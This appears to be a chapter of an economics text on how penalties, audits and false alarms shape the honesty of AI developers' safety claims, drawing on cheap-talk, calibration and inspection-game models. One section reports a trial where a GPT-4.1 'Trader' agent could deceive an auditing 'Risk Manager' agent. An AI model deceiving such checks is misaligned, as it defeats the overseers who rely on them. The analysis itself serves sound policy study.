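A literal reader who sees a report of 75 believes 75, which is five points too high. In the worked case, literal readers do not change what developers report, because an extra point in the report raises every reader's belief by one point. But if more than half of the audience is literal, exaggeration benefits the industry as a whole, because the average belief rises by more than the 2.5 points that each developer loses in penalties.

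Literal readers also benefit most from a stronger penalty here. Doubling *c* halves their error, while rational readers already knew the truth when they saw a score below the top group. A regulator that judged a penalty only by its effect on expert readers could conclude that the penalty had achieved nothing.

Kartik and colleagues also study a claimant that faces no penalty but has a partly credulous audience. The claimant wants the audience's average response to be a fixed amount *b* above the truth. If a share *q* of the audience takes claims literally and the rest is rational, the claimant overstates by *b*/*q*. When *b* is five points, it overstates by 10 points if half the audience is literal and by 50 points if a tenth is. Rational readers subtract the exaggeration, so the fewer literal readers there are, the more the claimant has to mislead each of them to reach the same average.

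The claimant gets exactly the average response it wants, whatever the share of literal readers, so it has no reason to stop exaggerating. Kartik and colleagues use this result to suggest why governments might force financial firms to separate research from investment banking. Such a rule would protect naive investors without affecting sophisticated ones, who can already decode the firm's advice. The case for intervention is at least as strong for an AI developer that always wants a higher rating, because the developer would not limit its exaggeration to a fixed amount.

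Even rational readers can subtract the right amount of exaggeration from a claim only if they know how much the claimant gains from a better rating. A start-up about to raise money may value each rating point three times as much as an established company does, and would then exaggerate about three times as much. Readers who don't know which kind of company made the claim cannot fully correct for this. A stronger penalty gives rational readers better information because it narrows the difference in how much the two companies exaggerate.

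### When the official measure is inexact

The worked case assumes that an auditor can compare a report with the truth. In practice, the auditor compares it with an official measure, which may differ from what the developer knows. For example, a developer might know that its model did unusually well on a test because the questions happened to suit it.

Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, add this complication to the same payoff and quadratic penalty. The penalty now depends on the distance between the report and the official measure. If this is the only penalty, the developer's report includes all of the measure's error. A stronger penalty reduces the overstatement but does not make the report more informative. Readers respond less to a report based on an unreliable measure, which also weakens the incentive to exaggerate. When *c* is 0.2, an error variance one quarter as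 large as the variance of true ability reduces the overstatement from five points to four.

Bertomeu and Cheynel then add a cost of deception, which grows with the distance between what the audience ends up believing and what the claimant believes. Having to compensate customers who relied on a misleading score could impose such a cost. It gives a developer a reason to correct for a test that made its model look better than the developer believes it is. With this cost in place, a stronger penalty for departing from the official measure does harm, because it pushes the developer back towards reporting the inflated result. US securities law has both kinds of penalty. The regulator can punish a material misstatement without showing that investors relied on it, whereas damages in court usually depend on the loss the misstatement caused.

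*Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) models claimants that each have an "anchor" the audience never sees, such as an auditor's internal risk score or an analyst's valuation model. Claimants face a penalty for reporting something different from their anchor. If the penalty is exactly zero, their reports can convey the truth only in coarse ranges. But as the penalty falls towards zero without reaching it, reports can come close to revealing the truth completely.

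This happens because a low cost lets claimants spread their reports over a much wider scale, so the differences between good and bad claimants become large compared with the random differences between their anchors. In Bertomeu's version, the truth and the errors are normally distributed. If the anchor's error has half the standard deviation of the truth, cutting the cost parameter from 2 to 0.1 reduces the audience's remaining uncertainty (variance) from 11% of its original level to 0.2%. It also multiplies the average exaggeration by 23, at the claimant's expense.

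This result shows that a larger reporting penalty can make reports less informative when the auditor's standard is a poor guide to the truth, but it does not justify weak penalties for AI developers. It requires a claimant that partly shares the audience's interests, so that too high a rating would hurt it, and that gains more from a better rating when the truth is better. A developer that values every extra point equally does not meet that condition. The result also assumes that reports can grow without limit, that the audience's response stays somewhat stable as the penalty shrinks, and that no one in the audience takes reports literally, since anyone who did would be badly misled.

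### Claims about probabilities

A developer might say that the chance of serious misuse in the coming year is below 1%. One year's outcome rarely proves such a claim false. If the true chance is 5%, there is a 95% chance that the year will pass without serious misuse. If misuse occurs, the developer can reply that unlikely things sometimes happen. A penalty that depended on that outcome would miss most false claims and occasionally punish a true one.

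An auditor can learn more from many claims together than from one. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time, those given a 70% chance about 70% of the time, and so on. Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, tested the calibration of the property website Redfin, whose "hot" label meant that a home had at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Of the 2,150 hot homes they tracked around Chicago, only 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time. One home without an accepted offer could not have exposed the error, but a gap this large across 2,150 homes is almost impossible to explain by chance.

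In their model, a forecaster incurs a penalty proportional to the average gap between the probabilities it announces and the true frequencies. The forecaster can avoid the penalty without revealing everything it knows, as long as its forecasts are right on average. In Kartik's model, by contrast, a very strong penalty brings every claim close to the exact truth.

One of Guo and Shmaya's examples amounts to a seller with 100 products, of which 25 are suitable for the customer. The customer buys any product that has at least a 50% chance of being suitable, and gains as much from a suitable product as it loses from an unsuitable one. Facing a severe penalty, the seller mixes the 25 suitable products with 25 unsuitable ones, says that each of these has a 50% chance of being suitable, and admits that the other 50 are unsuitable. These forecasts are all accurate, but the customer buys 50 products,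 half of them unsuitable, and is no better off than if it had bought nothing.

With a weaker penalty, the seller is tempted to slip more bad products into the 50% group. The customer removes the temptation by buying only some of the products in that group, and buys less often as the penalty gets weaker. In an example with three kinds of product, a seller facing a weak penalty also makes more extreme forecasts, because adding bad products to a group damages the accuracy of a very confident forecast more than a less confident one. Guo and Shmaya cite Airbnb's "superhost" label, which requires hosts to cancel less than 1% of bookings. A guest whose booking is cancelled, and who hears that another guest's recently was too, has good reason to doubt the label.

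Developers could use calibrated forecasts to hide AI risks in the same way. Suppose a developer knows that 900 of its customers each have a 0.1% chance of misusing its model, while another 100 each have a 9.1% chance. If it announces a 1% chance for all 1,000, about ten will misuse the model and the forecasts will look perfectly calibrated, even though they conceal which customers are high-risk. Jain and Perchet (2024) model an audience that takes forecasts at face value as long as they pass a calibration test, and punishes the forecaster if they fail. This audience would trust the developer completely. To discourage such concealment, a regulator would also have to reward developers for separating high risks from low ones.

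#### Whether rare catastrophes supply enough outcomes

Testing calibration requires comparing predictions with outcomes, and there are very few catastrophes to compare them with. To rule out a risk above 1% per deployment with 95% confidence, an auditor would need about 300 independent deployments without an incident. To rule out a risk above one in 10,000 per year, the auditor would need about 30,000 years of independent experience without an incident. Running a million copies of one model would provide fewer than a million independent trials, because the copies share the same flaws.

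Suppose a developer claims that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is one in 10,000, but knows it is one in 100. If outcomes are the only check, the chance of exposing the lie within a year is 1%. With the running example's gain of $100 million, deterring every such lie would take a fine of $10 billion.

If the catastrophe did happen, it would be strong evidence that the developer had lied, but that evidence would come only after the harm. Suppose half of the developers that make this claim are lying, and the true risk for each liar is one in 100. A catastrophe is a hundred times more likely with a liar than with an honest developer, so it would raise the probability that the developer responsible had lied from 50% to 99%.

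Combining many developers' forecasts would produce outcomes sooner, but it would mostly test the industry's average accuracy, so one careless company could go unnoticed among many careful ones. A more practical approach is to penalize errors in forecasts of frequent events, such as how many of 1,000 attempts to get around a model's safeguards will succeed. An auditor could score those forecasts within weeks. Using them to estimate the chance of a catastrophe would still require a judgement that the score does not test.

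## How often to audit, and whether the threat is believed

So far we have treated the detection probability as fixed, but someone has to decide how many claims to check and pay for the checks. Economists call this costly state verification, where one party knows a fact and another must pay to learn it. We assume for now that an audit always reveals the truth. A fairly small number of random audits can then keep every claimant honest, if claimants are sure the audits will happen. But if nobody lies, the audits find nothing, and the auditor is tempted to stop.

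### Which claims to check

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers an investor who finances a firm. Only the firm knows how much its project has earned, unless it pays for an audit. The firm's payment to the investor cannot depend on unaudited earnings, because the firm would report whichever figure let it pay least. The contract therefore has to set one fixed payment for all unaudited reports and require an audit if the firm says it cannot pay that much.

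Townsend proved that, under some further assumptions, the best contract of this kind requires auditing every report of earnings below a cutoff and none above it. Ordinary loans work this way, since the lender investigates only if the borrower defaults.

The auditor can ignore a firm's report that it has a lot of money, because the firm gains nothing by overstating the amount. By the same logic, a regulator should check claims that an AI model is safe but need not check admissions that it is dangerous.

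Townsend then showed that auditing at random can do better than auditing every report of low earnings. If every such report leads to an audit, a firm that hides high earnings is certain to lose them. Honesty is then strictly better for the firm, so the auditor can skip a few audits without tempting it to lie. In the same paper, Townsend called this a major criticism of the simpler contracts.

### How many claims to check

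In the running example, suppose the audit takes place before the audience relies on the claim, so a liar that is caught loses the gain and pays the fine. Suppose also that the gain from an unexposed lie stays at $100 million. As before, deterrence requires *d*(V + F) to be at least V. These audits never err, so *d* is the audit rate, and lying becomes unprofitable once that rate exceeds V/(V + F). That threshold is one half if the fine is $100 million, one fifth if it is $400 million, and one tenth if it is $900 million. If the audit came later and liars kept their gains, a fine of $100 million would deter lying only if the auditor checked every claim.

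Less valuable claims need fewer audits. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) considers students who report their own scores on a home exam, some of whom the teacher can retest. The chance of a retest rises with the reported score and falls as the penalty for lying grows. In the strictest version of the scheme, that chance is V/(V + F), where V is the value of the claim and F is the fine. With a fine of $100 million, a claim worth $50 million therefore needs an audit rate of one third.

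They also let the teacher give everyone a minimum grade without checks. This makes honesty more attractive to the weakest students, so the teacher can retest fewer of the others. In the running example, paying $20 million to each developer that admits its model is unsafe would cut the necessary audit rate from 50% to 40%. Meir and colleagues prove that no scheme that makes honesty every student's best choice and never punishes an honest student can achieve the same accuracy with fewer audits. In an example based on American incomes in 2013, capping the top tax rate at 25% cuts the share of people audited from 30% to 14.6% and lowers the average tax rate by only 0.3 percentage points.

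### Rewards for claimants found truthful

An auditor can also save money by rewarding claimants whose audits confirm what they said. Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, give an example in which half of the population has a wealth of 1, a quarter has 2 and a quarter has 3. An audit costs the tax collector 1. The collector can take everything a liar owns, but no more. This scheme raises the most revenue after the cost of audits:

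| Reported wealth | Tax if there is no audit | Audit rate | Tax if an audit confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0 | No audit |

An honest person with a wealth of 2 keeps all of it if audited and nothing otherwise, which averages 0.4. If the same person falsely reported a wealth of 1, they would have a 40% chance of keeping 1 and would otherwise lose everything. That also averages 0.4, so they would gain nothing by lying.

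The refund matters because only honest people can receive it. Suppose the collector instead charged 1.6 on all reports of 2, whether or not it audited them. Honest people with a wealth of 2 would pay the same on average, but someone with a wealth of 3 would gain more by reporting 2. To deter that lie, the collector would have to audit 43% of such reports rather than 20%.

Border and Sobel prove more generally that the most efficient schemes audit low reports more often than high ones, never audit the highest, and never charge honest people more after an audit. Honest people still prefer being audited if they dislike risk, a case Mookherjee and Png analysed in parallel work.

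A regulator could apply the idea by charging a $20 million fee to every developer that claims to be safe and paying $50 million to each one whose claim passes an audit. With a fine of $100 million, the regulator would again need to audit 40% of claims rather than 50%. Safe developers would recover the fee on average, so the lower audit rate would cost neither them nor the regulator anything. A small company might still be unable to risk losing the fee.

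### What happens without a commitment to audit

These schemes work only if the auditor carries them out. Border and Sobel point out that once everyone is honest, the collector already knows what an audit will find, and would have to pay for both the audit and the refund. Auditing nobody is then cheapest, and a developer that foresees this will lie.

Suppose the auditor has not committed in advance to auditing, and audits only when the expected saving exceeds the cost. It works for a government that saves $40 million whenever an audit catches a false claim, and each audit costs $2 million. If a share *p* of claims are false, an audit saves $40*p* million on average, so it is worth doing only if *p* is above 2/40, or 5%.

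If fewer than 5% of claims were false, the auditor would check none of them, and every unsafe developer would lie. If more than 5% were false, the auditor would check them all, and nobody would lie. In the only equilibrium, exactly 5% of claims are false, which leaves the auditor indifferent about auditing. The audit rate is V/(V + F), which leaves unsafe developers indifferent about lying. Since half of all developers are unsafe, one in 19 unsafe developers lies.

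Raising the fine from $100 million to $900 million lowers the audit rate that leaves unsafe developers indifferent from 50% to 10%. The share of false claims stays at 5%, because it depends only on the cost of an audit and the saving from catching a lie. In the table, the government's cost includes audits and the $40 million loss from each missed lie. The last column shows the results if the auditor has committed to a rate just high enough to deter all lying.

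| Fine ($ million) | Audit rate | False claims without commitment | Cost per 100 claims without commitment ($ million) | Cost per 100 claims with commitment ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 5% | 200 | 100 |
| 400 | 20% | 5% | 200 | 40 |
| 900 | 10% | 5% | 200 | 20 |

If the government can't commit to an audit rate, it gains nothing from the larger fine, because its total cost is $200 million either way. With a $100 million fine, it spends $100 million on 50 audits and loses another $100 million to missed lies. With a $900 million fine, it spends only $20 million on audits but loses $180 million to missed lies, because more false claims reach the audience.

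This is the paradox of the inspection game, a standard model of inspectors and the people they inspect. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) traced the usual belief in harsher penalties to what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, which treats an opponent's behaviour as a fixed probability. A driver deciding whether to speed cannot treat the police as a fixed risk like rain, because they respond to what drivers do. When neither side has a single best action, changing one side's payoffs changes the other side's behaviour.

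Tsebelis (1990) concluded that under many conditions, harsher penalties do not reduce crime in equilibrium. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, found the same in two more models, in which penalties changed only the behaviour of the police. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) notes that the equilibrium crime rate does not depend on the gain from crime either. It argues that this paradox disappears when the population is finite and behaviour evolves over time.

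Without committing to audits in advance, the auditor in the example can reduce lying only by making audits cheaper or more valuable. If an audit cost $1 million, 2.5% of claims would be false. A good reputation across the industry would make matters worse, because if only 4% of developers had unsafe models, an audit would never be worth its cost, and every developer with an unsafe model would lie whatever the fine.

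### Making the threat believable

The paradox assumes that neither side can commit before the other acts. If the auditor first publicly commits to an audit rate above V/(V + F), a lie loses more than it gains on average. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* that, under such a commitment, a larger penalty never leaves the auditor worse off, because the auditor can reduce its audit rate in proportion to the increase, which saves money and leaves the incentive to lie unchanged.

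Their result holds even if claimants settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the auditor. That possibility is a reason to announce slightly more audits than the theory requires. In one of their examples, the threshold is a 25% audit rate. At exactly 25%, claimants with a reason to lie are indifferent between lying and being honest, and if they all lie, the auditor's payoff is 0.25. Just above 25%, they are all honest and the payoff is almost 1.875.

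Das and colleagues also find that an auditor who publishes a simple, fixed schedule of audit rates can do as well as one who adjusts the rates after seeing how many claimants make each claim. This assumes that no single claimant can affect the totals, and that penalties rise no faster, in proportion, than rewards as claims become more valuable.

An announced plan to audit still needs something to enforce it. A dedicated budget helps because an auditor that cannot spend the money on anything else saves nothing by skipping audits, so auditing remains worthwhile however rare lies become.

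However, the budget has to be large enough to deter lying even if every developer claims to be safe. Suppose there are 200 developers, half of them unsafe, and the fine is $100 million. If all are honest, there are 100 safety claims, and 51 audits are enough to deter lying. But if all 200 claim to be safe, 51 audits cover only about a quarter of them, and lying is profitable. The analysis by Das and colleagues implies that with a budget of 100 audits or fewer, universal lying remains an equilibrium under every audit policy. To rule this out, the regulator needs capacity for about twice as many audits as it expects to carry out.

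Another solution is to let someone with different incentives set audit policy. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, shows that a government without full powers of commitment can do as well as one that has them by handing audit policy to a manager whose rewards depend only on publicly observable totals. It could not do as well by keeping control and committing itself to the same totals. Getting the manager to report honestly is a separate problem.

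Rewards for honesty require even more trust. Border and Sobel compare their tax collector to brigands demanding tribute from a village. Villagers who tell the truth may not believe that the brigands will leave empty-handed after going to the trouble of a search. If the only promise the brigands can credibly make is to take everything after a search, random audits lose their advantage. A scheme without randomness, which searches after some offers and never after others, then raises as much as any other. Border and Sobel suggest that the brigands might create a bureaucracy to enforce the original schedule, or swear an oath to a vindictive god.

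Developers may also doubt the auditor's ability. Harvard University's *The subtle game of audits* describes a working paper by Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser on weak and strong audit bureaus. If developers do not know which kind they face, a thorough early audit could deter lies by showing that the auditor is competent, even if it finds nothing wrong. An auditor that wants to keep its reputation for competence would have a reason to continue auditing honest developers.

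### Audiences that check claims themselves

Customers and investors rarely publish an audit schedule, and most cannot fine anyone. Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, ask whether such an audience can still keep claimants honest by paying to check their claims, when the only punishment for lying is that the audience thinks less of the liar.

In their example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Claimants in the top half truthfully say so, and those in the bottom quarter falsely say the same. The remaining quarter truthfully place themselves between 1/4 and 1/2, and the audience never checks them. A third of the "top half" claims are therefore false. The audience rates a claimant who says "top half" at 0.54 if unchecked, 0.75 if confirmed and 0.125 if exposed, and rates one who makes the more modest claim at 0.375. If claimants care only about their average rating,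 the audience checks 40% of the "top half" claims, so that a false "top half" claim and the more modest claim earn the same rating on average.

Members of the better of the two lower groups have a special reason to stay honest, because an audience that caught one of them lying would assume the liar came from the bottom quarter. Sadakane and Tam find that a check that reveals only whether a claim is false can therefore deter lying better than an equally costly check that reveals the claimant's true quality. Without a fine, liars whose true quality was revealed would just get the rating they deserved, so they would lose nothing by trying.

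In the equilibrium that is best for the audience, the information it gets from checks is worth exactly what the checks cost, so it benefits only because the threat of a check keeps some claimants honest. As in the inspection game, the threat is not believable if the audience already thinks too highly of claimants. With the cost per check used in the example, no equilibrium with checks exists once average quality is above about 0.90.

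### A trial with AI agents

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* tests audits on two AI agents running on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. A "Trader" proposes financial deals and a "Risk Manager" approves or rejects them. The software fixes the audit rate, so the Risk Manager cannot back out of its threat to audit. Each setting covers 200 proposals and is repeated five times.

The clearest result was for proposals that were within the risk limits but close to them. When the Trader gave no supporting claims, the Risk Manager approved at most about 9% of these. When the Trader added structured claims that an audit could check, such as that the risk was within the limit, the Risk Manager approved more than 96%. Fewer than 1% of all approved proposals broke the rules.

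The evidence that audits deterred lying is weaker. Lying should be profitable when the audit rate is below V/(V + F), where V is the gain from lying and F is the penalty. At a 30% audit rate, lying should therefore be profitable with a gain of 2 and a penalty of 1, where the threshold is 67%, and unprofitable with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, where it is 20%. Yet 0.4% of approved proposals broke the rules in the first case and none did in the second. In the main experiment, the share also stayed below 1% when there were no audits.

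The paper attributes its low rates of bad approvals partly to the threat of spot checks, and reports similar safety whether an audit covered one claim or all four. But the Trader may have made few serious attempts to deceive, which would also explain both results. The experiment's evidence that audits restrain dishonest agents is therefore weaker than its evidence that checkable claims help honest agents win approval.

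### What should set off an audit

An auditor can choose some claims at random and others because the stakes are high or in response to a complaint, a whistleblower or an accident.

*Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2020) studies a decision-maker who hears claims from several interested parties and cannot fine any of them. Under the best rule, the decision-maker verifies a claim only if the decision would be different without it. The paper compares this with merger control in the European Union, where the Commission opens a detailed investigation if a merger could have a large impact and its merits are unclear. A regulator following the rule would check an AI developer's safety claim only if permission to release the model depended on it.

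High stakes also make the threat of an audit more believable. If catching a lie saved the government $400 million rather than $40 million, an audit would be worth its cost once 0.5% of claims were false. But developers can predict such audits, and may try to keep a claim just below the level that triggers one.

Repeating the same report for long enough can also trigger audits. Ravikumar and Zhang (2012), in *Optimal auditing and insurance in a dynamic model of tax compliance*, consider taxpayers who start with a low income and may at some point move permanently to a high one. In their model, the best plan is to start random audits only after a taxpayer has reported a low income for more than a certain time. Similar reasoning could apply to a developer that reports, model after model, that its systems are still below some level of danger, because the report becomes less likely to be true as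 the models become more capable.

Complaints from customers or staff can weaken the inspection paradox because they tell the auditor where to look. If 30% of false claims but only 1% of true ones lead to a complaint, and the fine is $900 million, the auditor can deter lying by checking one complaint in three. A complaint is such strong evidence that it is worth checking even when very few claims are false. The share of false claims therefore falls from 5% to about 0.2%, without the auditor having to commit to checking.

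When the fine is small, complaints have the opposite effect and make lying more common than it would be without them. At $100 million, deterrence requires the auditor to catch half of all lies, but complaints expose only 30%, so the auditor would also have to check claims that drew no complaint. Those claims are more likely than average to be true, and checking them is worthwhile only once about 7% of all claims are false. The effect reverses at a fine of about $233 million, so the size of the penalty does matter when the auditor has a good source of tips.

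An accident is a worse trigger for an audit, even apart from the harm, because it usually happens after the audience has relied on the claim. If a developer keeps a $100 million gain from lying, a 30% chance of exposure deters it only if the fine is above $333 million. Developers can make complaints rarer by limiting what their staff know or discouraging them from speaking, and competitors may complain about true claims. Random audits avoid these problems and can catch lies that leave no visible sign, such as a false claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability no customer has yet tried to use.

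## Missed lies and false alarms

Auditors miss some lies and condemn some true claims. A regulator can make up for missed lies by imposing larger fines on the liars it catches. Larger fines don't make up for false alarms, because honest developers who are wrongly condemned pay them too. A fine therefore has to be large enough to deter liars but small enough that honest developers still find it worthwhile to make claims. If false alarms are common enough, no fine meets both conditions.

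### Trading detection for larger fines

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that if catching offenders is expensive, fines should be as high as possible. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* summarizes the reasoning. Offenders who care only about their average payoff respond to the expected penalty, *d*F, so a regulator can check less, raise the fine and get the same compliance for less money. In the running example, where a liar gains $100 million and keeps it, a $250 million fine deters all lying if the detection probability is 40%, and a $500 million fine does the same if it is 20%.

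Some evidence suggests that people respond to both the size of a penalty and the chance of getting caught. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when either increased. Younger drivers and those with older cars responded most to the fine, so the same fine deters some people more than others.

Ferraioli and Ventre (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms*, study an extreme form of Becker's trade. They want honesty to be obviously best, meaning that its worst result is at least as good as the best result of lying, even for people who can't work out what others will do. If the decision-maker can check everyone, some combination of checks and fines achieves this for any decision rule. With large enough fines, the expected number of checks stays constant however many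 people make reports, but they doubt that anyone could enforce such fines. They also prove that if some people can't be checked, for some decisions the number of checks must grow in proportion to the number of people.

Their model fines only liars, and one of their examples suggests how an auditor could do this with an imperfect instrument. A location tracker is accurate to within a known distance, and the auditor punishes only people whose reported location differs from the reading by more than that distance. Honest people are never punished. Small lies can go undetected, but a larger fine can offset this. The approach is harder to apply to a judgement such as whether a model gives serious help with weapons, because that judgement has no known margin of error.

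### The range of fines that works

Alongside the detection probability *d*, let *f* be the false-alarm probability, the chance that a true claim leads to punishment. Suppose the regulator checks only claims of safety, and a punished developer pays the fine but keeps what it gained. If the audience believes every claim, a liar expects to earn V − *d*F and an honest developer V − *f*F. A developer that makes no claim earns nothing and risks nothing. Liars therefore stop if *d*F is at least V, and honest developers still speak if *f*F is at most V. Both conditions hold when

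V/*d* ≤ F ≤ V/*f*.

Even at the smallest fine in this range, V/*d*, an honest developer expects to lose *f*V/*d*, which is a fraction *f*/*d* of its gain. The table gives four examples with a gain of $100 million.

| Audit | *d* | *f* | Fines that work ($ million) | Least that honest developers lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 40% | 5% | 250 to 2,000 | 12.5% |
| Accurate, but a tenth as frequent | 4% | 0.5% | 2,500 to 20,000 | 12.5% |
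| Harsh | 80% | 40% | 125 to 250 | 50% |
| Inaccurate | 10% | 8% | 1,000 to 1,250 | 80% |

The harsh audit catches twenty times as many lies as the infrequent one, but costs honest developers four times as much. The size of the fine needed depends on the detection probability *d*, and the burden on honest developers depends on the ratio of the false-alarm probability *f* to *d*. If *f* is greater than *d*, no fine works, because honest developers would stop making claims at a smaller fine than the one needed to deter liars.

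Checking more claims raises the chances of condemning a liar and an honest developer in the same proportion, so the ratio between them doesn't improve. Under Becker's trade, the regulator spends less on enforcement and raises the fine to match. This is safe for honest developers, on average, if the regulator saves money by checking fewer claims at random, but not if it does so by making each check less accurate. Even with fewer random checks, the few honest developers who are condemned pay much more, which could ruin a small company.

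Honest developers are no better off if the regulator also takes back the gain from anyone it punishes. The fine can then be smaller, but a wrongly punished developer loses its gain too, so an honest developer's smallest expected loss is still *f*/*d*.

False alarms can leave safe developers worse off than if nobody believed their claims. Each safe developer earns $50 million with no penalty and $87.5 million with the accurate audit and a $250 million fine. With the inaccurate audit, each earns at most $20 million, even though the audience believes every claim. In general, safe developers gain from full separation only if *f*/*d* is smaller than the share of developers that are unsafe. If nine in ten developers were safe, even the accurate audit would leave the safe ones slightly worse off than no penalty.

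With the inaccurate audit, safe developers might also all stay quiet. The audience would then think a silent developer had a 50% chance of being safe, so staying quiet would be worth $50 million. A safe developer that spoke up alone would earn at most $20 million, even if everyone believed it. A regulator could therefore choose a fine within the range and still hear no claims.

A smaller fine, which lets some unsafe developers lie, doesn't solve this. As before, the credibility of a claim is then *d*F/V, but a safe developer now keeps only (*d* − *f*)F. At 80% credibility, a safe developer keeps $70 million with the accurate audit and $16 million with the inaccurate one.

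The range also limits how well one fine can suit different companies. The fine has to deter the company with the most to gain from lying without silencing the one with the least to gain from telling the truth. This is possible only if the largest gain is no more than *d*/*f* times the smallest. The largest gain can be up to eight times the smallest with the accurate audit, but only 1.25 times with the inaccurate one. A regulator could set a different fine for each company, but would then have to estimate each company's gain.

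### Choosing a test to fit the claim

An auditor may have several tests to choose from, each with its own errors. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, study how to choose among them. In their model, the claimant reports its type and the decision-maker then picks a pass–fail test, as a shop might ask for a student card from someone who claims a student discount. The probability of passing depends on the claimant's true type and on the test.

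Any claimant can fail a test on purpose, as a good pianist can play badly. The decision-maker can therefore use a test to reserve a prize for claimants who can pass it, but not for those who can't.

Ball and Kattwinkel call one test "more discerning" than another, for a given type, if the auditor could randomly alter some of its results so that this type passes exactly as often as on the other test, while every other type passes no more often. Take three tests of a claim to be safe:

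- Test A fails 5% of safe developers and 40% of unsafe ones.
- Test B fails 20% of safe developers and 80% of unsafe ones.
- Test C fails 20% of safe developers and 40% of unsafe ones.

If the auditor used test A and then failed about 16% of the developers who passed, chosen at random, it would fail 20% of safe developers, the same as test C, and 49% of unsafe ones, more than test C. Test A is therefore better than test C at telling safe developers from unsafe ones. Neither A nor B can be adjusted this way to be as good as the other. With no limit on fines, A costs honest developers less, because its ratio of false alarms to detected lies is 12.5%, compared with 25% for B, but B deters lying with half the fine.

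Ball and Kattwinkel prove that if each type has a test more discerning than all the others, the decision-maker loses nothing by always giving claimants the test for the type they claim to be. A single number, the chance of passing that test, then describes each possible lie. The paper applies this result to a seller who can imperfectly check how much buyers value a product. As the checks improve, the seller's best scheme changes smoothly from ordinary pricing to charging each buyer the full amount the product is worth to them. Imperfect tests can therefore be useful, but the seller has to commit to the scheme in advance.

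### When cheats pass as often as honest providers

In the running example, an unsafe developer can avoid the audit by making no claim. In other settings, everyone faces audits, so honest people can't avoid the risk of a false alarm. In *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, Qazi (2026) considers networks where independent providers supply services such as data storage, wireless coverage or computing. Providers post collateral and lose some or all of it if they fail an audit.

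Since honest providers sometimes fail too, what deters cheating is the extra chance of failure it brings. The penalty has to be at least

gain from cheating / (cheat's chance of failing − honest provider's chance of failing).

With a gain of $100 million and the accurate audit's error rates, the penalty would have to be about $286 million, and an honest provider's expected loss would be $14 million. With the inaccurate audit, the penalty would have to be $5 billion, and the expected loss would be $400 million. The network has to pay providers enough to cover this loss, or honest ones will leave.

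Qazi proves that no amount of collateral will deter a provider from cheating if cheating saves it money and doesn't make it fail audits more often than an honest provider. Cutting the provider's future pay after a failed audit doesn't help either, because honest providers would suffer the cut at least as often. This result applies only when rewards and penalties depend solely on whether a provider passed or failed. More detailed audit records might make it possible to distinguish cheats from honest providers.

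Qazi expects the problem to be most severe for networks that audit computing work, such as running AI models, by sampling the output. The more closely a substitute that takes less computing resembles honest work, the smaller the difference between how often cheats and honest participants fail the audit, and the larger the penalty has to be. If cheats fail only one percentage point more often, the penalty has to be 100 times the gain from cheating. In such cases, Qazi recommends improving verification before adjusting the incentives.

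### When liars pay to avoid detection

So far, the detection probability has depended only on the auditor, but liars can also spend money to lower it, and a larger fine gives them more reason to do so. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, calls this the "detection avoidance principle": punishing an offence discourages some people from committing it, but encourages those who still commit it to try harder not to get caught.

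Suppose that a developer's lie has a 40% chance of detection if it spends nothing on concealment, 20% if it spends $10 million and 10% if it spends $30 million. A formula that fits these figures is

*d* = 0.4 / (1 + *e*/10),

where *e* is the spending in millions of dollars. A liar chooses *e* to minimize the total of its spending and its expected fine. The table shows the result, with amounts in millions of dollars.

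| Fine | Spent on concealment | Detection probability | Expected fine | Total cost of lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 40% | 10 | 10 |
| 250 | 22 | 13% | 32 | 53 |
| 500 | 35 | 9% | 45 | 79 |
| 756 | 45 | 7% | 55 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 53 | 6% | 63 | 116 |

When the fine is $25 million or less, a company that lies doesn't conceal it, because hiding the lie would cost more than it saved. Above that, larger fines lead to more concealment. Quadrupling the fine from $250 million to $1 billion only doubles the expected fine, because the added concealment halves the probability of detection. Larger fines still make lying less attractive, but concealment raises the fine needed to deter all lying from $250 million to $756 million.

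Honest developers bear much of the cost of this increase. If the auditor still condemns 5% of true claims, honest developers now expect to lose at least 38% of their gain, up from 12.5%. If liars can reduce the inaccurate audit's detection probability in the same proportions, deterring them requires a fine of about $3 billion. Honest developers stop making claims at $1.25 billion, so no fine can deter liars without also silencing honest developers.

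It is worse still if a liar can hide the truth completely. If hiding it cost $60 million, a liar whom everyone believed would earn $40 million, whatever the fine. More unsafe developers would lie until each claim earned only $60 million, so the credibility of a claim could never rise above 60%. Only honest developers would pay any further increase in the fine.

Becker's case for the highest possible fine therefore needs qualifying. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that when offenders can spend resources to avoid detection, the best fine may be lower than the maximum, because that spending is a loss to society. A fine large enough to stop every lie also stops this spending, so Malik's objection applies most directly where some people will offend anyway. Langlais, in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, found that the maximum fine is still best if offenders'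 efforts to avoid detection respond more to the frequency of sanctions than to their severity.

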